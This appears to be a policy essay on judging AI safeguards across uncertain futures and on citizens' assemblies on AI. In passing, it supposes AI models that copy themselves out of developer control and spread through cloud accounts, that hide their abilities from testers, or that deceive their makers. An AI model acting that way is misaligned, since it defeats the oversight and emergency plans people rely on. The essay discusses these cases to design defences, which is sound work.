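By 2024 the group had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and was preparing a report on the ten most important of each (OECD, 2024). Ranking policies by importance doesn't show how well they would work in different futures. The options could now be tested against four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress, which *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the OECD. Rating all 66 options in all four scenarios would take 264 judgements, which 54 experts could manage.

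Other exercises have led more directly to advice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) prepared with Canada's Privy Council Office, ends by urging governments to act immediately. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an unfolding crisis. It identifies what businesses and civil society could do under existing laws, from managing technical risks to maintaining public trust. Such measures are worth including in any comparison because they remain available in futures where governments do nothing.

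### What rival proposals take for granted

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five American AI policy proposals by their assumptions. It cites assumption-based planning and applies a similar idea. The proposals are OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, a framework from three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulation, a framework from US senators, and SB-1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

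All five proposals rely on companies disclosing information about AI development, on standards for managing risk, and on developers, users and governments sharing information. Four assume there are independent auditors with enough capacity and access to audit AI systems. Three need a framework for reporting incidents. Support for licensing is less consistent; for example, the academic paper favours it, but SB-1047 does not include it. Only SB-1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely. A proposal that doesn't mention a measure may still be compatible with it, so these counts may understate how much the proposals agree.

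If several proposals share an assumption and it proves false, they can all fail at once. Mina Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found auditors often lack independence and audit standards are poorly defined. If nobody fixes those problems, four of the five proposals lose something they depend on. Incident reporting poses a similar problem, because organisations have no standard way of doing it and few have adopted it.

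A government that can't choose between the proposals could therefore start by training auditors and agreeing on a format for incident reports. Mina Narayanan and colleagues recommend this kind of investment because it keeps several options open. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that the investment would hold up across different futures. Auditors are useful for many policies, but training them makes sense only if the government is likely to want at least one of them.

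### Filing emergency plans in advance

Most of these proposals aim to prevent harm, but *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) considers what happens when prevention fails. AI companies' safety policies set out when a company will tighten its safeguards or hold back a model. They don't coordinate what other companies, cloud providers and governments would do in a crisis, so those organisations may have to discuss it for the first time during one.

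Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with changing members would write a library of scenarios. In one example, an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Drills and real incidents would help improve the scenarios.

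Suppose an AI company's plan for an escaped model relies on a cloud provider to close, within an hour, the accounts the model is using, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, yet together they would give the model days to spread. The registry would reveal the conflict while there was still time to fix it, and nobody would have to estimate how likely such an escape is.

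Mengesha presents robust decision making as an alternative to disputed forecasts, and argues that people who can't agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond. The paper supports this with experiments on climate change in which players had to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even though they would all have gained from cooperating. The registry would tell organisations more about one another's intentions but not where the danger begins, so the experiments support it only indirectly.

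A basic version would need a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, reviewers, and regular exercises. It would cost little, so even people who think catastrophe very unlikely could accept it. Its main weakness is that organisations might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and making organisations post bonds that they lose if they don't act when their own triggers go off. A company that is sure the triggers will never go off should not mind posting a bond. If it refuses, it may be less sure than it claims, although companies also dislike fixed commitments because they limit flexibility.

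### Resilience when AI goes wrong

Emergency plans are part of resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is valuable in a wide range of futures. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI because people are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already complex and closely connected.

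Jackson describes four scenarios. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the damage from accidents, misuse and economic disruption grows from one to the next. The benefits far outweigh the damage in the mildest scenario, and the reverse is true in the worst. Resilience helps in every scenario and matters more as the damage grows.

Jackson illustrates this with two competitors, a leader who gets advanced AI first and a follower who gets it later but suffers 5% less damage. Suppose AI brings each of them 100 units of benefit a year and causes the leader 95 units of damage. The leader gains 5 units a year and the follower gains 9.75, so a follower who starts five years late catches up about ten years after the leader began. If the damage is only 20 units, catching up takes about 400 years.

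These figures don't include the cost of resilience. If cutting the damage by 5% costs 2 units a year, the benefit exceeds the cost only when the damage is more than 40 units a year. The case for resilience therefore also depends on an estimate, in this case of how much damage AI incidents do each year. Unlike the chance of extinction, that damage can be counted as it happens.

Many of the measures Jackson suggests are modest. People can keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach. Companies can limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour. Power and water operators can keep a way to run their systems without AI, and data centres can prepare to isolate one misbehaving system without shutting everything down. Some measures would also help during an ordinary software failure or cyberattack, so a sceptic has reasons to want them.

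However, Jackson's worst scenario stops short of human extinction or global destruction. That is sensible for a study of economic competition, but it leaves out the futures people disagree about most. Being able to work without AI helps a hospital cope with a week of disruption, but it offers little protection if people permanently lose control of AI.

### Sorting the safeguards

Some safeguards do enough good in ordinary futures to justify their cost, whatever the chance of catastrophe. The earlier threshold for adopting a safeguard, *C*/(*rL*), where *C* is its cost, *r* the share of the risk it removes and *L* the cost of a catastrophe, leaves out everyday benefits. If these are worth *B*, the probability of catastrophe, *p*, has to exceed only

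(*C* − *B*)/(*rL*).

If *B* is greater than *C*, the safeguard is worth having at any *p*, and people don't need to discuss *p* at all.

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. Incident reporting that costs 5 units and prevents 6 units of ordinary harm is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe. A licensing scheme that costs 60 units, prevents 10 units of ordinary harm and removes a tenth of the catastrophe risk is worthwhile only if that probability is above 5%. A pause that costs 500 units, has no everyday benefits and halves the risk is worthwhile only above 10%. A low-cost safeguard with everyday benefits can therefore win support from people who otherwise disagree.

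The following sorting is a judgement based on the expert evidence, not the result of a model.

| Safeguard | If catastrophe is very unlikely | If catastrophe is fairly likely | Does its merit depend on the catastrophe estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps companies and regulators fix ordinary faults | Can reveal near misses | Very little |
| Emergency preparation | Helps with outages and cyberattacks | Limits harm that spreads gradually, but perhaps not a sudden loss of control | Little |
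| External testing with published results | Finds security flaws and other faults | Can reveal dangerous abilities, if the testers are competent and models don't hide them | Little, if testing is quick and cheap |
| External testing that can block a release | Delays useful products | Can keep a dangerous model from the public | Quite a lot |
| Licensing of developers | Adds costs and may keep out small companies | Lets a regulator stop a reckless developer | A lot |
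| Free release of model weights | Spreads the benefits and weakens monopolies | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model | A lot |
| Long pause in development | Delays benefits for little gain | Gives people time to make AI safer | Almost entirely |

Incident reporting has the broadest support. The two camps want the public to learn of safety incidents quickly, the RAND panel liked incentives to disclose risks, and three of the five proposals that CSET studied call for incident reporting. The details of a reporting rule could still cause problems, especially if companies must publish information that helps attackers or competitors.

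The evidence on external testing is less clear. Both camps want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems, but the RAND panel put mandatory audits among the least promising measures. These results may not conflict, since the panel was also judging political feasibility. Still, before an assembly votes on a testing policy, it needs to know exactly what happens when a model fails. A sceptic loses little by accepting a policy that only requires a failed test to be reported publicly, but one that lets a regulator block the model, as the invented testing law does, works much like a licence.

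The dispute over releasing model weights is about concentration of power as well as catastrophe. In the OECD's group, some experts valued open-source models because they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, while others worried about misuse and accidents. Two people with the same estimate of catastrophic risk could disagree because one is more afraid of monopolies. They might still agree to allow free release of weaker models and argue only about the most capable ones. That argument matters because a regulator who later learns that a released model is dangerous can't recall the copies.

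A conditional pause depends less on the catastrophe estimate than an immediate pause does, because it has little effect until someone sees the agreed warning signs.

### Are the agreed safeguards just weak?

The most obvious explanation for the agreement on incident reporting and emergency preparation is that neither requires much of anyone. The RAND panel's two favourites, incentives and voluntary standards, leave companies largely free to do as they like. In California, for example, SB-1047 would have made developers liable for damage in some circumstances and required them to be able to shut down their models. After the governor vetoed it, experts produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which rests on the principle of "trust but verify". Later that year the state passed SB-53, a transparency law that Mina Narayanan and colleagues describe as less comprehensive than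 SB-1047.

Some evidence also suggests that moderate measures would leave a lot of danger. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the 272 experts also considered a future in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic safeguards. According to MIT Sloan, they still gave five kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than extinction, and adding the probabilities together would be misleading because the risks overlap. But people would consider risks this high intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. If the experts are right, an assembly that recommended only uncontroversial safeguards would be accepting a lot of risk.

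Supporters of modest measures can reply that these measures also provide information. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it. Incident reports and test results may show that AI is safer than worried experts think, or more dangerous than sceptics think, and governments can then adjust the rules.

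The pause from the earlier example shows how much this could be worth. It costs 500 units and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 10,000. One person puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%. Suppose incident reports give timely warning in half of the futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and a false alarm in 5% of the rest. The government could wait and pause only if it receives a warning. The table gives the expected gain or loss from each policy. It leaves out the reporting itself because its everyday benefits cover its cost.

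| Policy | Person who says 2% | Person who says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 0 |
| Pause now | −400 | +500 |
| Pause after a warning, if half of the warnings come in time | +20.5 | +430 |
| Pause after a warning, if a tenth come in time | −15.5 | +70 |

When half of the warnings come in time, both people would rather pause after a warning than never pause. The person at 20% would prefer to pause now but gives up only 70 units by waiting. When a tenth come in time, the person at 2% rejects the plan and the person at 20% gives up 430 units, so the two disagree again. The person at 2% breaks even when about 27% of warnings come in time. Incident reports are therefore most valuable if clear warnings come before an AI catastrophe.

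Modest measures can also save time. A government that already has trained auditors, a reporting system and tested emergency plans could respond in days to a warning that might otherwise take months to understand. It would also need the legal power to act, which sceptics may oppose. Some might accept incident reporting because it doesn't commit the government to further measures.

Politicians might adopt the easy measures and consider the problem solved. Mengesha similarly worries that the registry could create false confidence if organisations treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. An assembly could reduce this risk by recommending both the reports and what the government should do if their findings are bad.

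The two camps have begun the first half of that work. They said in Asterisk that they were developing measurements to help tell which of their two futures the world is heading towards. They did not say which stricter policies Narayanan and Kapoor would accept if the measurements supported *AI 2027*, or which safeguards the *AI 2027* team would give up if the measurements did not.

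## What citizen deliberations on AI and other technologies show

Experts can say what a safeguard is likely to do, but they have no special authority to decide how much delay or expense it is worth. Organisers in several countries have already brought members of the public together to discuss AI, mostly asking how they want the technology to be used. Under the proposal, organisers would instead ask which safeguards would do acceptably well whether AI turns out to be harmless or disastrous. A small think tank has come closest to putting that question to an assembly.

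### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, developed the Odyssean Process in 2023. The process has three parts, and the institute knew of nobody who had combined all three before.

Experts first scan for emerging risks and make structured judgements about them. In an early funding application, the Odyssean Institute chose the IDEA protocol for this step. Experts investigate a question, make private estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and an organiser combines the results. Next, analysts map how the risks affect one another, look for early warning signs, and search for policies that do well in many futures. They would use existing open models where possible to save time. Finally, about 100 randomly chosen citizens meet in an assembly to discuss their values, possible solutions and the main uncertainties. They then work with the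 analysts on policies that meet several criteria. The work can go back and forth between experts, models and citizens, but the assembly has the final say.

This is essentially RDM with citizens in place of officials. Jan Kwakkel, whose proposal for improving scenario discovery appeared earlier, was one of the trustees listed in the funding application. The process still involves probabilities, since experts using the IDEA protocol usually estimate them. The modelling is supposed to show whether a policy still works if those estimates are wrong.

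It is better for citizens to deliberate before they see the experts' findings, because they can then compare the experts' list of dangers with their own. If they begin with the experts' list, they may never think of anything that isn't on it. The worked example that the Odyssean Institute gave readers of its white paper, the redesign of a metro line, began with the experts. In reply to a critic, however, the institute said that the public should deliberate alone first and see the experts' findings afterwards, as it had agreed with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizen deliberations.

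The institute estimated that a pilot would cost about £12,000 for the expert panel and £50,000 for the assembly. It gave no separate figure for the modelling, which is likely to be the hardest part for AI. Another reader asked which parts could be cut if time was short, and whether anyone had run a past decision through the process to see if the outcome would have been different, which nobody had done. Each part has its own track record, but that doesn't show that the combination works better than, say, an assembly without a model.

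### The British assembly of 2026

The first full use of the process concerns AI and began in February 2026 with foresight exercises by experts on AI risk. The Odyssean Institute then announced a National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, due to end in November. The institute also plans a documentary about the process for early 2027.

The announcement names no futures, safeguards or pass marks and gives no recommendations, so there is no evidence so far that members compared policies across futures. They probably could not have done so in much detail, because the institute was still looking for fellows to help with "causal loop modelling of interconnected risks" as the assembly approached its main phase.

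A causal loop model is a diagram whose arrows show which factors raise or lower others. For example, competition between AI companies might shorten testing, shorter testing might lead to more accidents, and accidents might lead to stricter rules, which lengthen testing again. Citizens can read and dispute such a diagram, but the arrows alone don't show whether the stricter rules would arrive in time. Analysts would have to add strengths and delays to each arrow, and then vary them, to find out in which futures a safeguard fails.

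The House of the People, a British assembly run by the campaign group Assemble, also has an "AI Sitting", and its *The People's Charter* links to a charter on AI. This could be the institute's assembly under another name, since both organisations describe a UK citizens' assembly on AI. But the institute's announcement doesn't mention the House of the People, and the House first advertised its second sitting for 19 to 22 February, the month of the institute's expert exercises. The sitting may have moved to a later date. Without confirmation from either organiser, it would be a mistake to treat the House's charter as a result of the Odyssean Process.

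The House first sat in July 2025, when its 85 members met for three days. On the first day they heard from 75 local assemblies and drew up almost 60 proposals. On the second they listened to scientists, economists and other speakers. On the third they looked for flaws in the proposals before voting, asking, for instance, how to tax the very rich without hurting ordinary workers. Without using a model, they were doing a rough version of the search for conditions in which a policy fails.

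Byline Times' *'House of the People' Citizens' Assembly Provides Alternative to UK's Far-Right Descent* (2025) reports that the assembly's members backed a wealth tax and an arms embargo on Israel. More than 85% of them agreed on the top priorities. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the organisers drew members from people who had applied. They adjusted the draw for age, region, income and similar traits, but the campaign's politics were publicly known, and people who disliked them had little reason to apply.

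If a fifth of the public shared a campaign's views and these people were five times as likely as others to enter its lottery, they would make up 56% of the applicants. Balancing the draw by age and region would do little to correct that. An AI assembly that recruits this way could easily fill up with people who are already worried, much as the Harvard audience did.

### What other AI assemblies produced

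Most other assemblies on AI have dealt with its everyday use. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, organised in November 2025 with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The organisers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and brought together 40 randomly selected citizens. In the Liverpool City Region, residents met for four full days after a short online session, and Civic Data Cooperative's *Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the event as very successful. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* covers an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, in the US, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on the subject.

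The Global AI Dialogues were shorter but took place in more countries. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, report on 284 people who attended one-day events in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in 2024.

| Deliberation | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland | What role should AI play in society? | 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control | EPFL AI Center |
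| Liverpool City Region | How should the region use data and AI? | A charter of 11 principles | Civic Data Cooperative |
| Snohomish County | How should local government use AI? | 35 recommendations, out of more than 50 proposals | New America |
| Global AI Dialogues | Could generative AI or facial processing be part of a desirable future? | Conditions for using each technology, and strong support for binding rules | Ullstein and colleagues |

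These results show that lay people can produce sensible lists in a few days, but are weak evidence about robust safeguards. The Swiss members wanted AI to remain a "good servant" under meaningful human control. Both worried and sceptical experts would agree with that principle, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should block a model that may have hidden its abilities from testers. Members in Snohomish County didn't have to give up one recommendation to get another. Agreement is easy without such trade-offs, as it was for the AI agents that Anthis and colleagues tested.

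The EPFL AI Center's summary mentions no scenarios, but the Global AI Dialogues used them. Registrants chose to discuss either generative AI or facial processing, and the organisers then selected participants with a mix of ages, genders and levels of knowledge. Participants received reading material one or two weeks beforehand. On the day, they tried out the technology and joined a group, usually of four to seven people.

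Each group chose one of three topics that the organisers had selected, together with a "what if" question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing. Members mapped the direct consequences, then the consequences of those. Cards based on academic research prompted them to consider risks they might have missed. They voted on which consequences mattered most and rated how likely and how serious each one was. Finally, they described a future they would like and worked backwards to the measures that would lead to it, a technique called backcasting.

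This deliberation differs from the proposal in two ways. First, a group examined a single assumed future, in which society had adopted the technology, so nobody tested one measure against several futures. Second, participants rated how likely consequences were, while methods for deep uncertainty try to avoid requiring people to agree on likelihood. Participants apparently had no great difficulty with these ratings, but they were rating consequences such as inaccurate face matching and loss of privacy. People can judge those from experience, which they don't have for losing control of AI.

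Depending on the country, 96% to 100% of participants thought generative AI could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements, and 75% to 100% thought the same of facial processing. The condition makes the statement easy to accept, since sceptics and enthusiasts can have different requirements in mind. The participants' views on whom to trust are more useful for designing safeguards, because any body that can start a conditional pause will need the public to trust it to make AI safe. Participants discussing facial processing put an international AI safety institute among the bodies they trusted most to do this, and those discussing generative AI favoured an independent regulator.

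### Connecting a citizens' panel to a model

The Odyssean Process needs citizens to provide input that modellers can use, which proved hard in a British energy project. EDRC's *More art than science* (2025) describes a panel, broadly representative of the UK public, that discussed how to cut emissions from food. The panel met for two online information sessions and a day of in-person discussion. Researchers then produced new modelling based on the panel's views and presented it at another online session after the summer.

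The panel was good at describing the kind of diet it wanted for the country, but the researchers needed numbers for their model. Asking members what share of the population should be vegetarian by 2050 would have produced almost meaningless answers. The researchers instead made cards for different aspects of the food system, such as where food comes from and how far people should switch to alternative proteins. Each card represented a level of ambition. Members built a scenario by choosing the cards closest to their own ideas, and the researchers translated those choices and the members' discussions into assumptions for the model.

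EDRC found that with tighter constraints on the discussion, the modellers got better material but learned less about what people thought. The same trade-off would arise with AI. Members could choose among cards for a withdrawal time of one day, three days or two weeks, and an analyst could enter any of these in a model. But a member who thinks companies should not release such AI models at all would have no card to choose.

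Members also asked whether models might be biased towards the outlook of academic elites. This was a good question, and they had heard only an introductory talk that compared a model to a cake recipe. Members of an AI assembly could likewise be expected to notice that people choose what goes into a model.

The panel was more distrustful than the researchers had expected, and doubted even official statistics. Some members complained of "cow-bashing" after a talk on methane from livestock, and others criticised a speaker for using global figures for beef instead of British ones. Many seemed to trust a dairy farmer more than the academics. The complaint about the beef figures was reasonable, since production methods differ between countries. Trusting the farmer over the academics on emissions is harder to defend, although a farmer may well know best how a new rule would affect a farm.

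On AI, the equivalent of the dairy farmer might be an engineer from a leading company, who would have direct experience and probably a financial interest. Different engineers would tell the assembly very different things. Organisers can't settle the disagreement with neutral official figures, because none exist for catastrophic risk. They could have speakers from opposing sides question each other in front of the members, so that members can see which claims hold up.

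### Appraising options with high and low scores

An older method, deliberative mapping, lets lay people express uncertainty without any model. Jacquelin Burgess, Andy Stirling and colleagues developed it in Britain in the early 2000s and tried it on the shortage of organs for transplant. Citizens and specialists appraised the same options, which ranged from changing consent rules to using animal organs, and met to question one another. Participants chose and weighted their own criteria, then scored every option twice on each criterion, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones.

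Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives each option a low and a high total. The gap between the two shows how uncertain a person is about the option, and comparing people's results shows where they disagree. If a citizen and a specialist have similar scores but different weights, more evidence is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

The method is attractive for AI safeguards because members can fill in the scores themselves. But like Hurwicz's rule, it keeps only the best and worst cases, so it doesn't record in which futures a safeguard does badly. In the invented example with four futures, testing would get no credit for doing badly in just one of them.

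A simple remedy is for assembly members to write down, beside each pessimistic score, what would have to happen for the safeguard to do so badly. A note such as "Testing scores 20 if models can hide their abilities" already gives a scenario from the members themselves. Analysts can collect these notes, combine the ones that describe the same scenario, and ask everyone to score every safeguard under each scenario.

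Science museums in the United States have held more visual public forums on natural hazards. Participants discuss how heat waves, drought, heavy rain or rising seas would affect different groups in a community, choose measures to make it more resilient, and then look at maps or other displays of the consequences. Seeing the consequences gives people a reason to revise their choices, which is the core of RDM. However, the forums depend on knowing which streets will flood. An equally convincing display of an AI catastrophe would mostly reflect the designer's assumptions, and its vividness alone could make that future seem more likely.

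### Can citizens judge catastrophic risks?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp critique research on human extinction and other global catastrophes and make an influential case for involving the public. They argue that the field's leading approach depends on a "techno-utopian" moral outlook that most people don't share. In that outlook, a catastrophe is terrible mainly because it would destroy a vast and technologically advanced future. People with other values might define the danger differently, or accept different sacrifices to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes could happen separately from the ethics of ideal futures, to make the field more diverse, and to submit its policy recommendations to democratic scrutiny.

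They also worry that fear of extinction can be used to justify dangerous measures. Safeguards carry this risk. A regulator with the power to inspect every large computer might prevent a catastrophe, but a future government might misuse the same power. AI experts have no special claim to decide how to balance those two dangers.

The argument is convincing about values but less so about facts. The threshold at which a pause becomes worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the harm of waiting, and that comparison can't be left to the people who study the subject. But a fair lottery doesn't improve anyone's estimate of how often tests miss a dangerous model.

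One reader of the Odyssean white paper objected that the successful assemblies it cites dealt with mainly moral matters such as abortion. The reader said that British planning policy already gives the public a large say, with bad results, because people care more about changes to their own neighbourhood than about benefits spread thinly across the country. The same problem might arise with catastrophic risks. The Odyssean Institute replied that these risks have an even larger moral component, since people must decide whom to protect first and what to pursue despite the danger. It added that policies made with the public are easier to enforce.

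The planning example is weaker than it first appears, because people who object to a new building usually live beside it, whereas a lottery selects mostly people with no particular stake. But the reader is right that a question with a moral component can still have a technical one. A member who wrongly believes that any AI model can be switched off at once will misjudge every safeguard, even if their values are sound.

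Experience with lay panels is encouraging up to a point. Connected by Data (2024) says of a public panel on AI that people with no previous knowledge could understand the subject quickly and at relatively little cost. They may not have followed how programmers write an algorithm, but they understood how it would affect their families and friends. The organisation campaigns for public participation, so it is not a neutral judge. Its evidence also concerns effects on daily life, which ordinary people know most about. That experience is more relevant to incident reporting and emergency plans for hospitals than to the behaviour of an AI system that deceives its makers.

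It therefore makes sense to give experts and citizens the tasks each can do. Experts can set out what would have to be true for a safeguard to fail, including where they disagree. Citizens can decide which failures are tolerable, who should bear the burdens and how much caution they want. These tasks overlap somewhat, because experts' values affect which failures they think are worth mentioning.

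The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right aim. In a passage that the Odyssean Institute quotes, he objects that democratising AI takes a lot of resources and is morally short-sighted, and recommends making existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic instead. A parliament that properly supervised an AI regulator might achieve more than a weekend assembly, but the two can work together if the regulator has to answer the assembly in public.

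The public seems to want a role in decisions about AI. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI. The article presents a report that calls for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

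In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues that slogans won't slow the development of dangerously powerful AI, but that a citizens' assembly could if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both the leading laboratories and national governments. The case for independence is strong because companies profit from moving fast and governments fear falling behind their rivals, so either could steer the assembly's agenda towards the answer it wanted.

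Because a global assembly would be independent, nobody would have to follow its recommendations. If its 150 members reflected the world's population, about 26 would come from China and six from the United States. The leading AI companies are based in those two countries, whose governments would be free to ignore the other 118 members. An assembly might still change what politicians think the public will accept, but it could not force them to act.

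The pace of AI development is also an unusually hard subject for the methods described here, because people's views on an immediate pause depend so heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. A citizens' assembly on the subject would do well to start by discussing which warning signs should lead to a pause and who should check them.

### Who controls the futures, the options and the pass marks?

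Even when an assembly deliberates freely, others can largely determine its result, starting with the question they set. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Participants could discuss how a model should answer but not whether OpenAI should build it, and the teams' advice left the company free to release models as it liked. The Odyssean Institute also criticises the programme for assuming that the present kind of AI is here to stay and can improve democracy.

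The institute has similar complaints about a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a representative sample of Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants' list included the statement "AI should be more convenient", which the institute blames on the organisers giving people too little context. The resulting rules affected only part of the model's training. The criticism is fair, and the institute's own assembly ought to meet the same standard. The institute holds that participation without real authority is symbolic, yet its announcement mentions no government or company that has promised to act on the assembly's result.

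Control over the list of futures is less visible. The Global AI Dialogues gave groups "what if" questions that assumed society had adopted the technology. That is a reasonable way to study consequences, but a group that starts there will spend the day discussing how to make the technology acceptable. An organiser can just as easily create the opposite bias by presenting four futures in which people lose control of AI and one in which they keep it. A safeguard that works only in disasters will then pass in most of the listed futures.

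A computer model makes this kind of control harder to detect. Another reader of the Odyssean white paper compared the process with the German *Planungszelle*, or planning cell, an older form of deliberation by randomly selected citizens. Members of a planning cell can understand the whole procedure and so check that nobody has manipulated it. The reader warned that once the result depends on advanced statistics, the experts' model becomes a "single point of failure" that could cancel the democratic part of the process unnoticed.

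The reader suggested that members could first agree on the procedure, supervise the modelling, or receive models from several expert teams. The Odyssean Institute answered that it would teach members about the limits of models and that specialists in deep uncertainty are well aware of the danger. Of these ideas, using several teams seems the most valuable. Members with a few hours of instruction can't audit a model, but they can see that two teams reached different conclusions and ask why. Someone who expects AI to be transformative could lead one team, and someone who expects it to be a normal technology could lead the other.

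Setting pass marks takes less expertise, so organisers have no good reason to do it alone. They can avoid choosing a pass mark by showing the results at every level. In the invented example, testing and the pause compare as follows.

| Pass mark | Futures in which testing passes | Futures in which the pause passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 to 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 41 to 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 51 to 70 | 3 | 2 |
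| 71 to 75 | 2 | 1 |
| 76 to 80 | 2 | 0 |

A member who would settle for 35 can see that the pause does better, and one who insists on 60 can see that testing does. Neither has to accept a figure that a facilitator picked. The table also shows them that they disagree about what counts as good enough, which they can discuss without mentioning probabilities.

Members should also be able to add futures, and it is safer to let any member propose one, requiring only a coherent account of how it could happen. If 5% of the public has a particular worry, for instance that a safeguard would let one company take over the market, an assembly of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one person who shares it, and an assembly of 100 has a 99% chance. But if a future needs the backing of a tenth of the members, a 40-person assembly has only a 14% chance of containing the necessary four at the start.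 One or two people would then have to persuade others, possibly against the advice of confident experts.

Adding futures can also distort the result. If several members propose versions of the same disaster, counting each version separately can change which safeguard passes most often. Organisers can guard against this by reporting the results with and without the added futures. Members should know before they vote if a safeguard wins only because similar futures were counted separately.

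Members' right to reject is as important as their right to add. They may reasonably refuse to put deaths and delayed products on a single scale from 0 to 100, since that would fix in advance how many delayed products count as much as one death. Analysts can then keep two measures, each with its own pass mark, and count a safeguard as passing only where it meets both. Members may also strike out a safeguard they consider unacceptable in principle, such as permanent surveillance of researchers, however well it performs. The organisers should record the reason and leave the safeguard's scores in the published table, so that others can see what the assembly gave up.

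All of this takes time between meetings. If a member proposes a new future on Saturday, modellers cannot test every safeguard against it by Sunday. The EDRC panel waited until after the summer for its results. Organisers who want members to shape the analysis will have to space the sessions weeks apart and keep some of the modelling budget for questions that members raise along the way.
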